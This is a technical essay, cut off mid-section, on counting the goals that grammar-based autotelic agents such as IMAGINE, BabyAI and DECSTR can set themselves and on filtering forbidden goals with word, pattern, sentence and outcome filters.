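# Listing and blocking forbidden goals for agents that draw their goals from a grammar

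## Agents that set themselves goals in sentences

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard case, an engineer writes a single reward function, a rule that gives points for winning at chess, for example, and the agent trains only on that task. Autotelic agents instead set their own goals, practise reaching them and score their own attempts. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed the adjective, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal), in their survey of the field, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers in developmental robotics, who build machines as models of child development, wanted agents that widen their skills as children do when they invent problems for themselves in play.

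A policy is the function that picks an agent's next action. An ordinary policy takes only the current state of the world as input, because its goal never changes. An agent that sets its own goals needs a goal-conditioned policy, which also takes a goal as input. This policy is a function Π : S × Z → A, where S is the set of states, Z the set of encoded goals and A the set of actions. One network can then make the agent fetch a cup when given one goal and walk to a corner when given another.

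The agent also needs a test of success, since no engineer is there to check whether the cup has arrived. The survey by Colas and colleagues therefore defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact code for the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. This matters for anyone who wants to forbid goals, because screening the codes does not check the functions that measure progress.

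Early agents that set their own goals expressed them as coordinates (put the block here) or as pictures of a desired scene. Sentences have some advantages over both. They are abstract, so "grow any blue object" can describe many arrangements of the world, while a picture shows only one. Their words can also be recombined, which lets an agent state a goal unlike anything it has yet achieved, whereas agents that generate goal pictures from past experience tend to propose more of what they have already seen. People can also read sentences, so someone who can't program can tell the agent what it has just done, and a designer can read a list of goals and understand each one.

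### IMAGINE and its Playground

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes the clearest example, an agent called IMAGINE, and Playground, the small simulated world built for it. The system is tiny by present standards and, by design, uses no pre-trained language model. But the paper includes the whole vocabulary and all the rules, which makes the system a good example for thinking about listing goals.

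Playground is a flat square. The agent is a hand that can slide in any direction and open or close its grip. Each scene holds three objects from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, water and food. Every object is a shade of red, blue or green. Each goal is a short sentence about going to a zone, grasping an object or growing a living thing, such as "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" or "grow any animal". The hand makes a living thing grow by bringing it a supply (animals take food or water, plants only water). The grammar yields 256 goals that the agent can achieve, plus some, like "grow red lamp", that are well formed but impossible.

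The hand shares its environment with a social partner, a hard-coded program that stands in for a human caregiver. Before each attempt, the agent tells the partner its goal, and the partner arranges the scene to make the goal feasible, for example by adding a red cat if the sentence mentions one. After the attempt, the partner describes in sentences what the agent has brought about, whether or not that was the agent's goal.

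One round of learning runs as follows.

1. The agent picks a goal sentence from those it knows. At the very start it knows none, and feeds its policy random numbers instead.
2. It acts for a fixed number of steps.
3. The partner describes the final scene. "You grasp red door" loses its first word and joins the agent's stock of goals as "grasp red door".
4. The agent trains its reward function, a learned judge that takes a scene and a goal sentence and returns 1 if the sentence is true of the scene and 0 if not. The partner's descriptions serve as the true examples, and the known sentences that the partner did not mention serve as the false ones.
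5. The agent trains its policy on stored attempts, with the judge supplying the reward. Much of this practice uses hindsight relabelling, that is, it treats an old attempt as if the goal had been something else.

After thousands of rounds, the agent may also start making up goal sentences by swapping words in the ones it knows. Whether or not it does, nobody tells it what to do next.

The partner describes only some of the achievable goals. Colas and colleagues held back dozens of sentences as a test set, including every sentence about grasping a fly or growing a plant. In new scenes, the trained agents achieved the goals the partner had described about 95 per cent of the time. On the held-back goals, agents that made up their own sentences succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and agents that could not still succeeded 51 per cent of the time.

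### A fixed list, a grammar, free text

An agent's goal space is the set of all goals it can give itself, and how a designer might police that space depends a good deal on how it was built.

The simplest set of goals is a fixed list. The survey by Colas and colleagues describes agents that choose among N objectives, each with its own hand-written reward function. One such agent's objectives are to reach particular objects, such as guitars and keys. To forbid an objective, the designer deletes it from the list. Because the designer also wrote each reward function, an objective's label is unlikely to mean something the designer didn't expect.

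In a goal grammar, the designer writes a vocabulary and rules that generate the goal sentences. Playground's few dozen words produce goals that no one wrote individually, but a computer can still list them all. The meaning of these sentences is less certain than in a hand-written list, because the judge in IMAGINE learns from examples what counts as "grasp red cat" and can learn it slightly wrong.

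Some agents write their goals in ordinary language. No set of grammar rules generates these goals, so they can't be listed in advance, and anyone who wants to police them has to assess each one as it appears.

Most recent agents are built around a language model and can choose their goals fairly freely. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a closed set. Its agent works in a text world derived from Playground, with about 20 million combinations of instruction and starting scene, and picks from a given sample of these according to how fast it expects to improve on each. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an open-ended agent, which proposes its own task when the user gives none and may rewrite or replace one the user gives.

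Engineering cannot fully remove the conflict between making a goal space easy to check and making learning open-ended. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended if, over an infinite horizon, it keeps producing things that an observer considers novel. An observer who has listed every sentence in a finite grammar may still be surprised by the outcomes, but not by the goals as worded. Researchers in this field would therefore like, in the long run, to get rid of the finiteness that makes a goal space easy to check.

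### Striking out the bad ones

If a designer can list every goal that an agent might set itself, the designer can read the list and forbid the unsafe ones before training starts. The forbidden goals form a blocklist, and the agent may pursue any other goal. A stricter variant is an allowlist, where the agent may pursue only the listed goals.

No published experiment seems to have put a blocklist on an agent like IMAGINE, but something similar has been used with language-model agents. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an unattended session in which the agent chose its own tasks after the user had been away for half an hour. A preset policy allowed inspection, reporting, tool-making and reversible local maintenance, and prohibited external publishing, payments and destructive changes to the system. The policy combined an allowlist with a blocklist, but it covered kinds of task instead of sentences.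 The session was meant to show that the agent could work productively with little oversight, so it gives only weak evidence about how firmly such a boundary holds. Filters on self-made tasks are common, but the ones that *Is this machine playing?* (2026) surveys do not test for harm. In those systems, language models write their own training problems, which are filtered by how interesting they are, by the rewards they lead to or by whether a program can verify the answer.

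When researchers who build autotelic agents discuss control, they talk far more about teaching than about prohibition. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) think that an agent that decided everything alone, with no regard for people's needs and no ethics, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose letting the agent keep its own goals but influencing either how it represents goals or how it picks among them. They argue that IMAGINE already has a mild version of this, because the partner describes only some events, and its descriptions shape the goals the agent can form. They acknowledge that the partner in those experiments never pushed the agent towards one goal over another, and that nobody had shown IMAGINE taking instructions, although it could in principle.

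*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) goes further, claiming in one sentence of its introduction that people can use language to align autotelic agents with human preferences because language conveys morals and values. Its experiments do not test that claim, but they show how much it matters which accomplishments the agent's partner names. The agent worked in the kitchen of a text-based science game, where the harder goals involved freezing and boiling water. When the partner named only accomplishments from a short list of 14 relevant goals, the basic agent scored about 72 on those goals. When the partner named everything the agent accomplished, the agent collected some 50,000 goals, such as nesting containers inside one another. It scored zero on the short list because trivial attempts crowded out useful ones, though that run was stopped at half the usual length.

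This is decent evidence that a selective partner can steer an agent towards some goals. It doesn't show that a partner's silence keeps an agent away from others, and IMAGINE's 51 per cent on goals that the partner never mentioned suggests that silence may not be enough.

### Never chosen, never learned, never happens

That figure also shows that "blocking a goal" can mean several things. Suppose the designer of Playground wants to protect flies, and the forbidden outcome is the agent holding a fly.

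The designer may want the agent never to choose the goal, which is the aim a blocklist serves most directly. It removes the sentences about grasping flies from the list of possible goals, so the part of the program that picks goals cannot pick them. In the IMAGINE experiments, the agents that could not make up sentences never set out to grasp a fly, because they drew their goals only from what the partner had described, and the partner never described a grasped fly. Their designers did not intend this as a safeguard.

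A designer may also want the agent never to become able to reach a forbidden goal. The same agents fell short of this. When the experimenters gave them the held-back sentences at test time, they succeeded about half the time, averaged over the whole set. They had learned what grasping is from other objects and what a fly is from sentences about growing flies, and could combine the two. The experimenters were testing generalisation, though, and left close relatives of nearly all the held-back sentences in the training set. A designer trying to suppress a skill would remove far more, so the figure does not measure how well deliberate suppression would work. The difference between what an agent chooses to do and what it is able to do still matters in practice, because Colas and colleagues look forward in their survey to people setting goals for trained agents directly. A user could then type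 a sentence that the agent would never have picked.

Finally, the designer may want the outcome never to happen, whatever the agent was trying to do. An agent reaching for a red cat can grasp a fly by accident. Such untargeted outcomes are common in IMAGINE. The agent begins with no goals, and it gets its first ones when its hand happens to do something its partner can describe. When Colas and colleagues measured exploration, they counted interactions with objects "whether they were targeted or not". The agent can also choose a goal and fail to achieve it. It sometimes sets out to grow a piece of furniture and carries supplies to it, but nothing grows.

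*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this last distinction as one between transient and invariant goals. Transient goals direct an agent to a target, such as a destination for a self-driving car. Invariant goals are constraints that it must keep at all times. Pursuing transient goals, however well chosen, does not guarantee that the agent avoids bad outcomes. The definition that the survey takes from psychologists covers both kinds, because it defines a goal as a future object that an organism is committed "to approach or avoid". Playground's grammar can express only goals of approach. Every sentence in it begins with *go*, *grasp* or *grow*, so a designer who wants the agent to leave the flies alone cannot express that in the language the agent uses to set its goals.

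## Counting and listing every goal a grammar allows

A computer can list every goal that a grammar allows, but whether a person can then read the list depends on its length.

Each rule of such a grammar specifies what may fill a slot. Some fillers are plain words, and others contain further slots. Computer scientists call this kind of grammar context-free because the words around a slot don't affect what may fill it. To list the sentences, a program starts with the slot for a whole sentence, puts in each possible filler in turn, and keeps filling the remaining slots until only words are left.

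Counting the sentences takes much less work than listing them. The numbers of choices multiply when a rule puts slots side by side, so three colours and ten animals make thirty phrases. They add when a rule offers alternatives. The count is correct if the rules can't produce the same sentence in two ways, which is true of both grammars worked through below.

### Playground's 255 sentences

The rules for Playground, the small world of the IMAGINE agent, fit on half a page.

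- *Go* takes one of nine zones: the centre, four sides and four corners. That gives 9 sentences.
- *Grasp* has two patterns. In one, a colour word (red, blue, green or "any") comes before a noun. The nouns are the 32 object types plus five category words: animal, plant, living thing, furniture and supply. That gives 4 × 37 = 148 sentences. The other pattern is "grasp any red thing" and its blue and green versions, which adds 3, for a total of 151.
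- *Grow* has the same two patterns but accepts fewer nouns: the 20 living things and the three category words that cover them. That gives 4 × 23 + 3 = 95 sentences.

The total is 9 + 151 + 95 = 255 sentences. At ten seconds each, a person could read them all in about 43 minutes.

Playground's ten animals include the human, so eight of the goals contain that word, among them "grasp any human" and "grow red human". In Playground, a human is just another coloured object that the hand can pick up, but a designer who borrowed the grammar for a real robot would want to read the list and find those eight goals before switching the robot on.

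Listing the goals also helps designers check their work. Colas and colleagues report 256 achievable goals, one more than their printed rules produce. The rules leave out "grasp any thing" and "grow any thing", but adding both would give 257. The slip, if it is one, doesn't affect their results. It would matter more to someone writing a blocklist. If the published number is wrong, the list of 255 is complete, but if the software accepts a sentence that the printed rules omit, nobody will find it by checking those rules. It is safer to generate the list from the code the agent runs, then compare it with the documentation.

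The same paper has a second apparent discrepancy, between its text and its table of test sentences. The text gives four sentences held back for testing that contain the word "flower" and 48 about growing plants, while the table has eight and 44. The four sentences about growing flowers fit both categories, and they are counted under growing plants in the text but under "flower" in the table. Both versions add up to 64 test sentences.

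### Which sentences belong on the list

The 255 sentences describe goals the agent can achieve, but an agent may also try for things it can't achieve, and a blocklist has to cover those too.

Being grammatical, meaningful and achievable are separate properties of a sentence. A sentence is grammatical if the rules generate it, and achievable if the agent can bring about a state of the world that makes it true. Meaning is harder to define. Colas and colleagues call a goal meaningful if the agent can use its reward function, a learned test of success, to interpret the goal from related ones it already knows, and so learn purposeful behaviour from it. "Grow red lamp" can be meaningful in this sense, even though it is unachievable in Playground, where lamps never grow. An agent that has watched animals grow has some idea of what a growing lamp would look like and can attempt the task.

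The printed rules leave out "grow red lamp" because they let *grow* take only living things, so the designers built a fact about their world into the grammar. If *grow* accepted every noun that *grasp* accepts, there would be 151 sentences about growing and 311 in all. The extra 56 would be about growing furniture, food and water. Colas and colleagues class such sentences as syntactically correct but unachievable.

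A blocklist should start from the full list of goals the grammar allows, including those the agent can't achieve, because an agent can do harm while failing. IMAGINE's attempts to grow furniture do no damage in Playground, but a hypothetical household robot with the same vocabulary would pour water over an electrical appliance if it tried to grow a lamp. A designer who had listed only the achievable goals would not have seen "grow a lamp" on the list.

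The labels are also open to question. Colas and colleagues list "go right bottom" among the sentences that are syntactically correct but unachievable. But their printed rules contain only "bottom right", so the sentence isn't grammatical under those rules. Most people would also take it to mean a corner the hand can easily reach. It seems wiser to list every goal the agent's program will accept and sort them afterwards.

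Colas and colleagues suggest that an agent could automate part of the sorting by training several reward functions and dropping the goals on which they disagree, since their outputs would tend to differ on a meaningless sentence. They left the idea for future work, and they wanted it for efficiency, because meaningless goals waste practice. It would do little for safety, because the reward functions may agree on a meaningful but forbidden goal such as "grasp any human".

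### What one recursive rule does

Playground's list of goals is finite because no rule in its grammar leads back to itself. Each slot the program fills therefore brings it closer to a string of plain words.

Suppose the designer adds a rule that a goal may also consist of two goals joined by "and". This rule is recursive, meaning it uses the thing it defines. It allows "grasp red cat and go top", then "grasp red cat and go top and grow any plant", and so on, with no longest sentence. A single recursive rule makes the language infinite, provided that the program can reach the rule from the start, can stop applying it, and adds at least one word each time it applies it.

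A program can still list an infinite language in the sense that every sentence eventually appears. It prints all the single goals, then all the pairs, then all the triples, and so on. But it never finishes, so nobody can check the whole list. The designer must then either test sentences with a filter instead of listing them, or limit their length.

Limiting the number of goals in a sentence makes the list finite again, but it may still be too long to read. With at most three Playground goals per sentence, there are 255 + 255² + 255³, or about 16.6 million, possible sentences. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than five years of nonstop reading to review them all.

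Some designers impose such limits for reasons unrelated to safety. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) presents a platform for training agents to follow written instructions in a grid of rooms that hold balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agents don't choose their own goals, but the instruction language, Baby Language, works just like a goal grammar, and the paper lists all its rules. To keep instructions readable for people, the rules let "and" join at most two clauses and allow only one "then" or "after you" per sentence, so the longest instruction has four clauses.

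De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, treat this as a general problem for anyone who writes an artificial language. Connecting words greatly increase the number of possible combinations, and the resulting sentences are often ones no person would say. They cite a question from another dataset with so many verbs and names that it is hard to follow. They question whether research on such languages tells us much about real users. Their advice to restrict the connecting words also helps a designer with a blocklist, because it keeps the list finite.

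### Twenty-five quintillion instructions

A finite set of goals can still be enormous. Baby Language has a vocabulary of 31 words, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues put the number of possible instructions at 2.48 × 10¹⁹, or about 25 quintillion. The published rules show where that number comes from.

The calculation starts with the phrase that picks out an object, such as "the red ball on your left". It has an article ("the" or "a"), one of six colours or none, a noun, and one of four location phrases or none. Each noun therefore has 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 phrases. The four nouns give 280 phrases, 70 for doors and 210 for things the agent can carry. The grammar has four kinds of clause.

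| Clause | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| go to (any object) | 4 × 70 | 280 |
| pick up (ball, box or key) | 3 × 70 | 210 |
| open (door) | 1 × 70 | 70 |
| put (ball, box or key) next to (any object) | 210 × 280 | 58,800 |
| All clauses | | 59,360 |

Call the number of clauses C. The next rule allows either one clause or two with "and" between them, which gives

S = C + C² = 3,523,668,960.

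A full instruction is either one of these units alone or two of them with a connector between them, and there are two connectors, "then" and "after you". The total is therefore

S + 2S² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹,

which matches the published figure. The agreement also confirms how the rules work. If an agent could be told to pick up a door or open a ball, the total would come to 2.53 × 10¹⁹ instead.

Very little of this total comes from variety in what an agent can do. More than 99.99 per cent of the instructions have four clauses, and most differ only in how they combine the same parts. Many also repeat another instruction in different words. "And" does not specify an order, so swapping the two clauses it joins leaves the task unchanged. Likewise, "open the door after you go to the key" sets the same task as "go to the key, then open the door". Removing these repeats divides the total by about eight,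 leaving about three quintillion instructions.

No one can read such a list, which would take nearly eight trillion years at ten seconds per instruction. Even a computer that printed a billion instructions a second would need almost 800 years, so a designer can use the complete list in calculations but never have the list itself.

### Reading the clauses instead

One person could, however, read all 59,360 clauses in about 165 hours, or roughly four working weeks. If the designer forbids a clause, a program can reject every instruction that contains it, without anyone reading those instructions.

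This shortcut is sound only if harm never depends on two clauses together. Suppose two doors form an airlock. Opening either one is safe, but the goal "open the red door and open the blue door" lets the air out. A reviewer who reads one clause at a time will approve both clauses. Checking every ordered pair of clauses would take more than a thousand years.

A reviewer can shorten the work further by deciding which details matter. The *put* clauses make up 99 per cent of the total, because each names two objects. The other 560 clauses take about an hour and a half to read. If articles and location phrases make no difference to safety, only 644 distinct clauses remain out of the 59,360, which a person could read in under two hours. Each of these shortcuts assumes something about where harm comes from. For example, ignoring location is reasonable if all red balls are alike, but not if the one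 behind the agent is holding a door shut.

A clause also has to mean the same thing wherever it appears. Baby Language largely meets this condition because it has no words such as "it" or "them" that refer back to an object mentioned earlier. Ordinary speech is full of such words. In De Vries and colleagues' example, "pick up my shoes, then bring them to the living room", a reviewer can't judge the second clause without knowing what "them" refers to, and in a conversation that object may have been mentioned several sentences earlier. A clause-by-clause review therefore suits artificial languages much better than the way people talk to machines.

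Even a perfect review of the clauses covers only the agent's goals, not what it does to reach them. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues deliberately leave the means out of their instructions, so an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door or move obstacles without being told to. In one of their examples, the agent must pick up a grey box, then go to a grey key and open a door. The scene also contains a green door that needs a green key, which the instruction never mentions. Removing every clause about opening a green door would not prevent the agent from opening that door on the way to another goal.

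### Listing by sampling

Sometimes a designer can't list the goals by expanding a set of rules, because the program that generates them is too complex to analyse or differs slightly from its written rules. The natural alternative is to run the program many times and record every goal it produces.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, did this with one level of BabyAI to divide its instructions into training and test sets, not for safety. They reset the level a million times, drawing a new scene and a new instruction each time, and got just over 5,500 different instructions. Most instructions came up fewer than 500 times, but some came up more than 4,000 times.

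That level uses all four kinds of clause and the location phrases, but only one clause at a time. The grammar therefore allows 59,360 instructions, and the million draws produced fewer than one in ten of them.

Part of the reason may be chance. A goal that comes up with probability p on each draw has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of never appearing in n draws. In a million draws, a goal with a probability of one in ten thousand is practically certain to appear. A goal with a probability of one in a million has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing, and for one in ten million the chance is 90 per cent. Rare goals may also be numerous. Fifty thousand goals with a probability of one in ten million each would together account for one draw in 200, yet a million draws would miss about 45,000 of them.

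A grammar can easily produce some clauses far more often than others. Suppose a program picks one of the four verbs with equal probability and then fills the slots at random. A quarter of the draws fall on the 70 *open* clauses and another quarter on the 58,800 *put* clauses. In a million draws, each *open* clause comes up about 3,600 times and each *put* clause about four times.

But this cannot fully explain the missing instructions. With those frequencies, a million draws would still produce all but about 840 of the 59,360 clauses. The real software must therefore draw clauses far more unevenly, or there must be many that it never issues. The second possibility is quite plausible, since Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built each level to issue only tasks that an agent with a certain set of skills can solve. The count by Xie and colleagues doesn't show which explanation is right. The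 two cases call for different responses from a designer, because a rare goal will turn up if the program runs for long enough, but a goal that the program never issues won't appear unless someone changes the program or the agent gets its goals from somewhere else.

The number of goals that appear exactly once, divided by the number of draws, gives a standard estimate (Good–Turing) of the probability that the next draw will be a new goal. If a thousand goals appear exactly once in a million draws, roughly one further draw in a thousand will bring a goal that isn't on the list. This gives the designer some idea of how often the list will fail, but it doesn't identify the missing goals. Harmful goals could be among them, since there is no reason to expect harmful goals to be more common than others.

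A goal that is rare in the sample may not stay rare once an agent chooses its own goals. Colas and colleagues explain that in the version of IMAGINE that doesn't invent sentences, the agent picks evenly among all the goals it knows. If the partner describes an event only once in a hundred thousand attempts, that one description adds it to the known goals, and the agent then chooses it as often as any other.

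An agent may also be able to reach goals that the list missed. Xie and colleagues trained their agent on recorded attempts at 3,325 of the instructions, about 60 per cent of those they had found, and tested it on the rest. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time on the instructions it had trained on and 82 per cent of the time on the new ones. The new instructions used familiar words in familiar patterns, as one would expect of sentences that a sample from a grammar leaves out.

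## From a forbidden outcome to a filter on sentences

A designer usually thinks of a prohibition in terms of what must not happen in the world, such as a robot picking up a person. But a blocklist for an agent like IMAGINE consists of goal sentences, so the designer has to translate the prohibition into the agent's language. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) warns that people make errors when they have to restate their protection needs in a radically different language. Such errors are easy to make in Playground, where the vocabulary lists "human" among the ten animals.

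Suppose the agent must never aim to grasp or grow a human, where growing a human means bringing them food or water. The designer could enforce this with any of four kinds of filter.

- A word filter rejects every goal that contains a banned word.
- A pattern filter rejects every goal in which certain words occur in a certain arrangement.
- A sentence filter rejects every goal that exactly matches an entry on a list.
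- An outcome filter rejects goals according to the states of the world that would fulfil them, whatever their wording.

### Eight sentences name a human, but thirty allow one

Banning the word "human" removes 8 of Playground's 255 sentences, but many more allow the forbidden outcome. An agent that sets out to "grasp any animal" also succeeds if it picks up a human, as does one that sets out to "grasp any red thing" and picks up a red human.

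| Words after the verb | With *grasp* | With *grow* |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue, green or any + human | 4 | 4 |
| red, blue, green or any + animal | 4 | 4 |
| red, blue, green or any + living thing | 4 | 4 |
| any red, any blue or any green + thing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

Acting on a human can therefore fulfil 30 sentences, and 22 of them remain after the ban on the word. Of those 22, eight are about animals, eight about living things and six about things of a given colour.

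The count depends on each sentence's satisfaction set, which is the set of all outcomes that would achieve it. An outcome is one verb applied to one type of object in one colour. "Grasp red human" has one outcome in its satisfaction set. "Grasp any animal" has 30, because there are ten types of animal, each in three colours, and three of those outcomes involve a human. The prohibition covers only six outcomes: grasping or growing a red, blue or green human.

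Write S(g) for the satisfaction set of a goal g, and F for the set of forbidden outcomes. A designer can then choose between two rules:

- block g if every way of achieving it is forbidden, S(g) ⊆ F;
- block g if any way of achieving it is forbidden, S(g) ∩ F ≠ ∅.

The narrow rule blocks 8 sentences, the same ones as the ban on "human", and the broad rule blocks 30.

An outcome has to be a single event, not a whole scene. "Go top" is true of a scene in which the hand has reached the top of the square, even if the hand is holding a human. If S(g) contained every scene in which the sentence is true, the broad rule would block "go top" and nearly everything else the agent could do. The rule is useful only if it applies only to the event that makes the sentence true, which means it controls only what the agent aims at.

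### How the four filters cope

A word filter can catch all 30 sentences if the designer bans four words instead of one: "human", "animal", "living_thing" (a single word in Playground's vocabulary) and "thing". No other sentence contains any of these words, so the filter blocks no acceptable sentences. This is partly luck, because the four words are objectionable after both verbs. If the designer decided that the agent may bring people food and water but must not pick them up, only the 15 *grasp* sentences would be objectionable, but the word filter would still block all 30.

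A pattern filter can tell the two verbs apart. It might reject "grasp" followed by a colour, "any" or both, and then one of the four words. A looser pattern that rejects any goal with "grasp" somewhere before "human" works on Playground's short sentences. But if the grammar later allows two goals joined by "and", it would also reject "grasp red cat and grow any human", which the designer meant to permit.

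A sentence filter is a list of the 30 sentences. It is the easiest filter to check, because the list shows exactly what is blocked, but it works worst when the grammar changes. If "and" can join two goals, there are 255² = 65,025 new sentences, of which 255² − 225² = 14,400 contain at least one of the 30. The old list misses all of these, including "Go top and grasp red human". The word filter catches all 14,400 unchanged, and so does a carefully written pattern filter that covers "grow" as well as "grasp".

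An outcome filter needs a way to check whether a forbidden outcome has occurred. This is simple in Playground because the agent's input gives each object's type, colour and size, whether the hand is holding it, and how these have changed since the attempt began. A few lines of code can therefore check whether the hand is holding a human or whether a human has grown. But the agent chooses its goals as sentences, so the designer still has to find out which sentences lead to the scenes this code detects.

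The designer can work backwards by setting up each of the six forbidden outcomes and recording every sentence that correctly describes it. Seven sentences describe a grasped red human: "grasp" with "red" or "any" before each of "human", "animal" and "living thing", plus "grasp any red thing". Repeating this for all three colours and both verbs, then removing duplicates, gives the 30 sentences.

To compile the blocklist, the designer needs a version of the social partner, the program that describes scenes, that leaves nothing out. Colas and colleagues programmed the partner to leave out the test sentences. These include all four about grasping an animal and all four about growing a living thing, so a blocklist compiled from the partner's descriptions would miss 8 of the 30. Where no complete describer exists, the designer could use an agent's learned reward function instead, but the blocklist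 would then inherit any mistakes the reward function makes.

### Blocking the category or making an exception

Blocking all 30 sentences also rules out a lot of harmless behavior. Humans are one of 10 types of animal, 20 types of living thing and 32 types of object. An agent forbidden to "grasp any animal" loses a goal it could nearly always pursue without touching a human.

In Playground, every type of object has its own noun, so the filter still lets the agent aim for any harmless outcome, such as grasping a dog, a cat or a cactus. But the broad terms "animal" and "living thing" disappear from its goals, and it has no other way to practise with those ideas, because an object's description gives its type but not its category. Colas and colleagues wanted the agent to carry what it learned about one kind of thing over to another, and broad words help with that.

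Blocking broad goals would limit an agent more in a world where many objects have no name of their own. A robot that tidies a playroom, for example, might have no word for most of what is on the floor. If it can't pursue "put any small thing in the box" because a hamster is a small thing, it may have no narrower sentence to use instead.

The alternative is to keep the broad goal and add an exception, as in "grasp any animal other than human". This replaces S(g) with S(g) \ F, the same set without the forbidden outcomes. If the designer rewords all 22 broad sentences this way and drops the 8 that name a human, 247 goals remain instead of 225. Playground's grammar has no phrase for exceptions, so the designer would have to add one.

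The agent would also have to learn what the phrase means, which is hard because IMAGINE's reward function learns from examples. "Grasp any animal" differs from "grasp any animal other than human" only in scenes where the hand is holding a human, so until the agent has seen such a scene, it may ignore the last three words. The designer could stage such scenes in simulation, or teach the phrase with harmless exceptions ("any animal other than cat") and hope that the agent applies it correctly to humans. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on an agent of this kind.

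Writing the exception by hand is safer than leaving it to learning. The designer can keep the sentence "grasp any animal" and add the hand-written outcome test to the measure of success, so that an attempt counts as a success only if the learned judge accepts it and no human has been grasped or grown. This works as long as the test can recognise humans reliably, which is trivial in Playground, where each object carries a label, but much harder with a camera.

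### Listing the outcomes themselves

The translation is easier for agents that set their goals as outcomes and treat sentences as a separate layer. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes one such agent, DECSTR, a simulated robot arm at a table with a red, a green and a blue block.

DECSTR describes the table with nine yes/no relations. Three state whether each pair of blocks is close together. Six state whether one block is above another, and there are twice as many of these because red above green differs from green above red. A goal is a full set of nine answers, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible goals. Most are physically impossible, such as red above green and green above red at the same time. Akakzia and colleagues count 35 that the arm can actually achieve, and their breakdown by difficulty confirms the total:

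| Arrangement | Number |
|---|---|
| No stack, at most one pair of blocks close together | 4 |
| No stack, two or three pairs close together | 4 |
| A stack of two, with the third block far away or close only to the bottom one | 12 |
| A stack of two with the third block close to both, or a pyramid | 9 |
| A stack of three | 6 |
| Total | 35 |

Suppose the designer wants to forbid towers of three because they might topple. The designer would then remove six entries from the list, one for each order of the blocks. At ten seconds each, reading all 35 entries takes about six minutes, and even the full 512 would take less than an hour and a half.

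Blocking a forbidden outcome by filtering sentences would be much harder. DECSTR first practises reaching arrangements, then learns language from 5,000 examples that each combine a starting arrangement, a sentence and a final arrangement. It then takes instructions in 102 simple sentences, such as "put red close_to green", and generates a goal arrangement to match. Akakzia and colleagues point out that this sentence fits a pyramid, a blue-green-red pile and a dozen other arrangements, so an instruction that doesn't mention a tower can produce one. For a given starting arrangement and sentence, an average of 16.7 final arrangements count as success, nearly half of the 35. If the designer blocked every sentence that a tower could satisfy, few instructions would be left.

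In practice, trained agents given the same instruction 50 times produced 15.6 different arrangements on average. An agent built more like IMAGINE, which learned directly from sentences, averaged only 4.2 on the instructions it could follow. An agent with fixed habits may never reach the dangerous part of a satisfaction set, but a designer can't count on that. Researchers also value varied behaviour because it lets an agent try something else after a failure.

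Because each sentence corresponds to a set of arrangements, exceptions need no new vocabulary. DECSTR handles "and" by taking the arrangements that two sets share, "or" by merging the sets, and "not" by taking every known arrangement outside a set. "Close to green, but no tower" is one set minus another. On 500 random combinations like this, the agents succeeded 74 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 94 per cent within five attempts, compared with 89 and 99 per cent for single instructions. Those figures don't show how often a failed attempt ended in an arrangement the instruction ruled out.

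A designer should still check the arrangement rather than rely on the sentence. In five tests, between 1 and 7 per cent of the arrangements that DECSTR generated did not match the sentence. An approved sentence can therefore lead to a forbidden goal, but a filter that compares the nine answers with the list of six towers will catch every such goal before the arm moves.

However, an outcome filter can forbid only what its relations can express, and DECSTR's nine relations don't cover a block teetering on the edge of the table or one the arm has thrown across the room. The list of combinations also grows quickly with the number of blocks. Since n blocks have 3n(n − 1)/2 relations, four blocks have 18 relations and 262,144 combinations, and five have 30 relations and over a billion combinations. Beyond three blocks, the designer has to write a rule such as "no block above a block that is above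 another" and let a program apply it.

### What can be proved about word strings

Word and pattern filters are much cruder than outcome filters, but they can handle an infinite number of sentences exactly, which no list can do.

The tool for this is the finite automaton, an imaginary machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a sentence one word at a time, and each word determines its next state. It accepts the sentence if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. A machine that looks for the word "human" needs only two states, *clean* and *caught*. It starts in *clean*, moves to *caught* when it reads "human", and stays there. The Aho–Corasick algorithm, a standard method from the 1970s, builds such a machine from any finite list of banned phrases and finds all of them in a single pass through the text.

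A set of sentences is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly that set. If the sentences containing a banned pattern form a regular set, so do the sentences without it, because the designer can take a machine that accepts the first set and has exactly one move for every word in every state, then swap its accepting and non-accepting states. After the swap, the two-state machine accepts a sentence if it finishes in *clean*.

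In 1961 Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir proved that for any context-free grammar and finite automaton, another context-free grammar generates exactly the sentences they share, and showed how to build it. *On the Intersection of Context-Free and Regular Languages* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2022) sets out the construction.

1. Replace each slot X in the grammar with labelled copies (p, X, q). Each copy means "fill X with words that take the machine from state p to state q".
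2. Rewrite each rule in every way that makes the states join up, so that each part begins in the state where the previous part ended.
3. Allow a plain word in a copy only if the machine really makes that move when it reads the word.
4. Start only from copies of the whole-sentence slot that run from the machine's starting state to an accepting one, and delete any slots that can never be completed.

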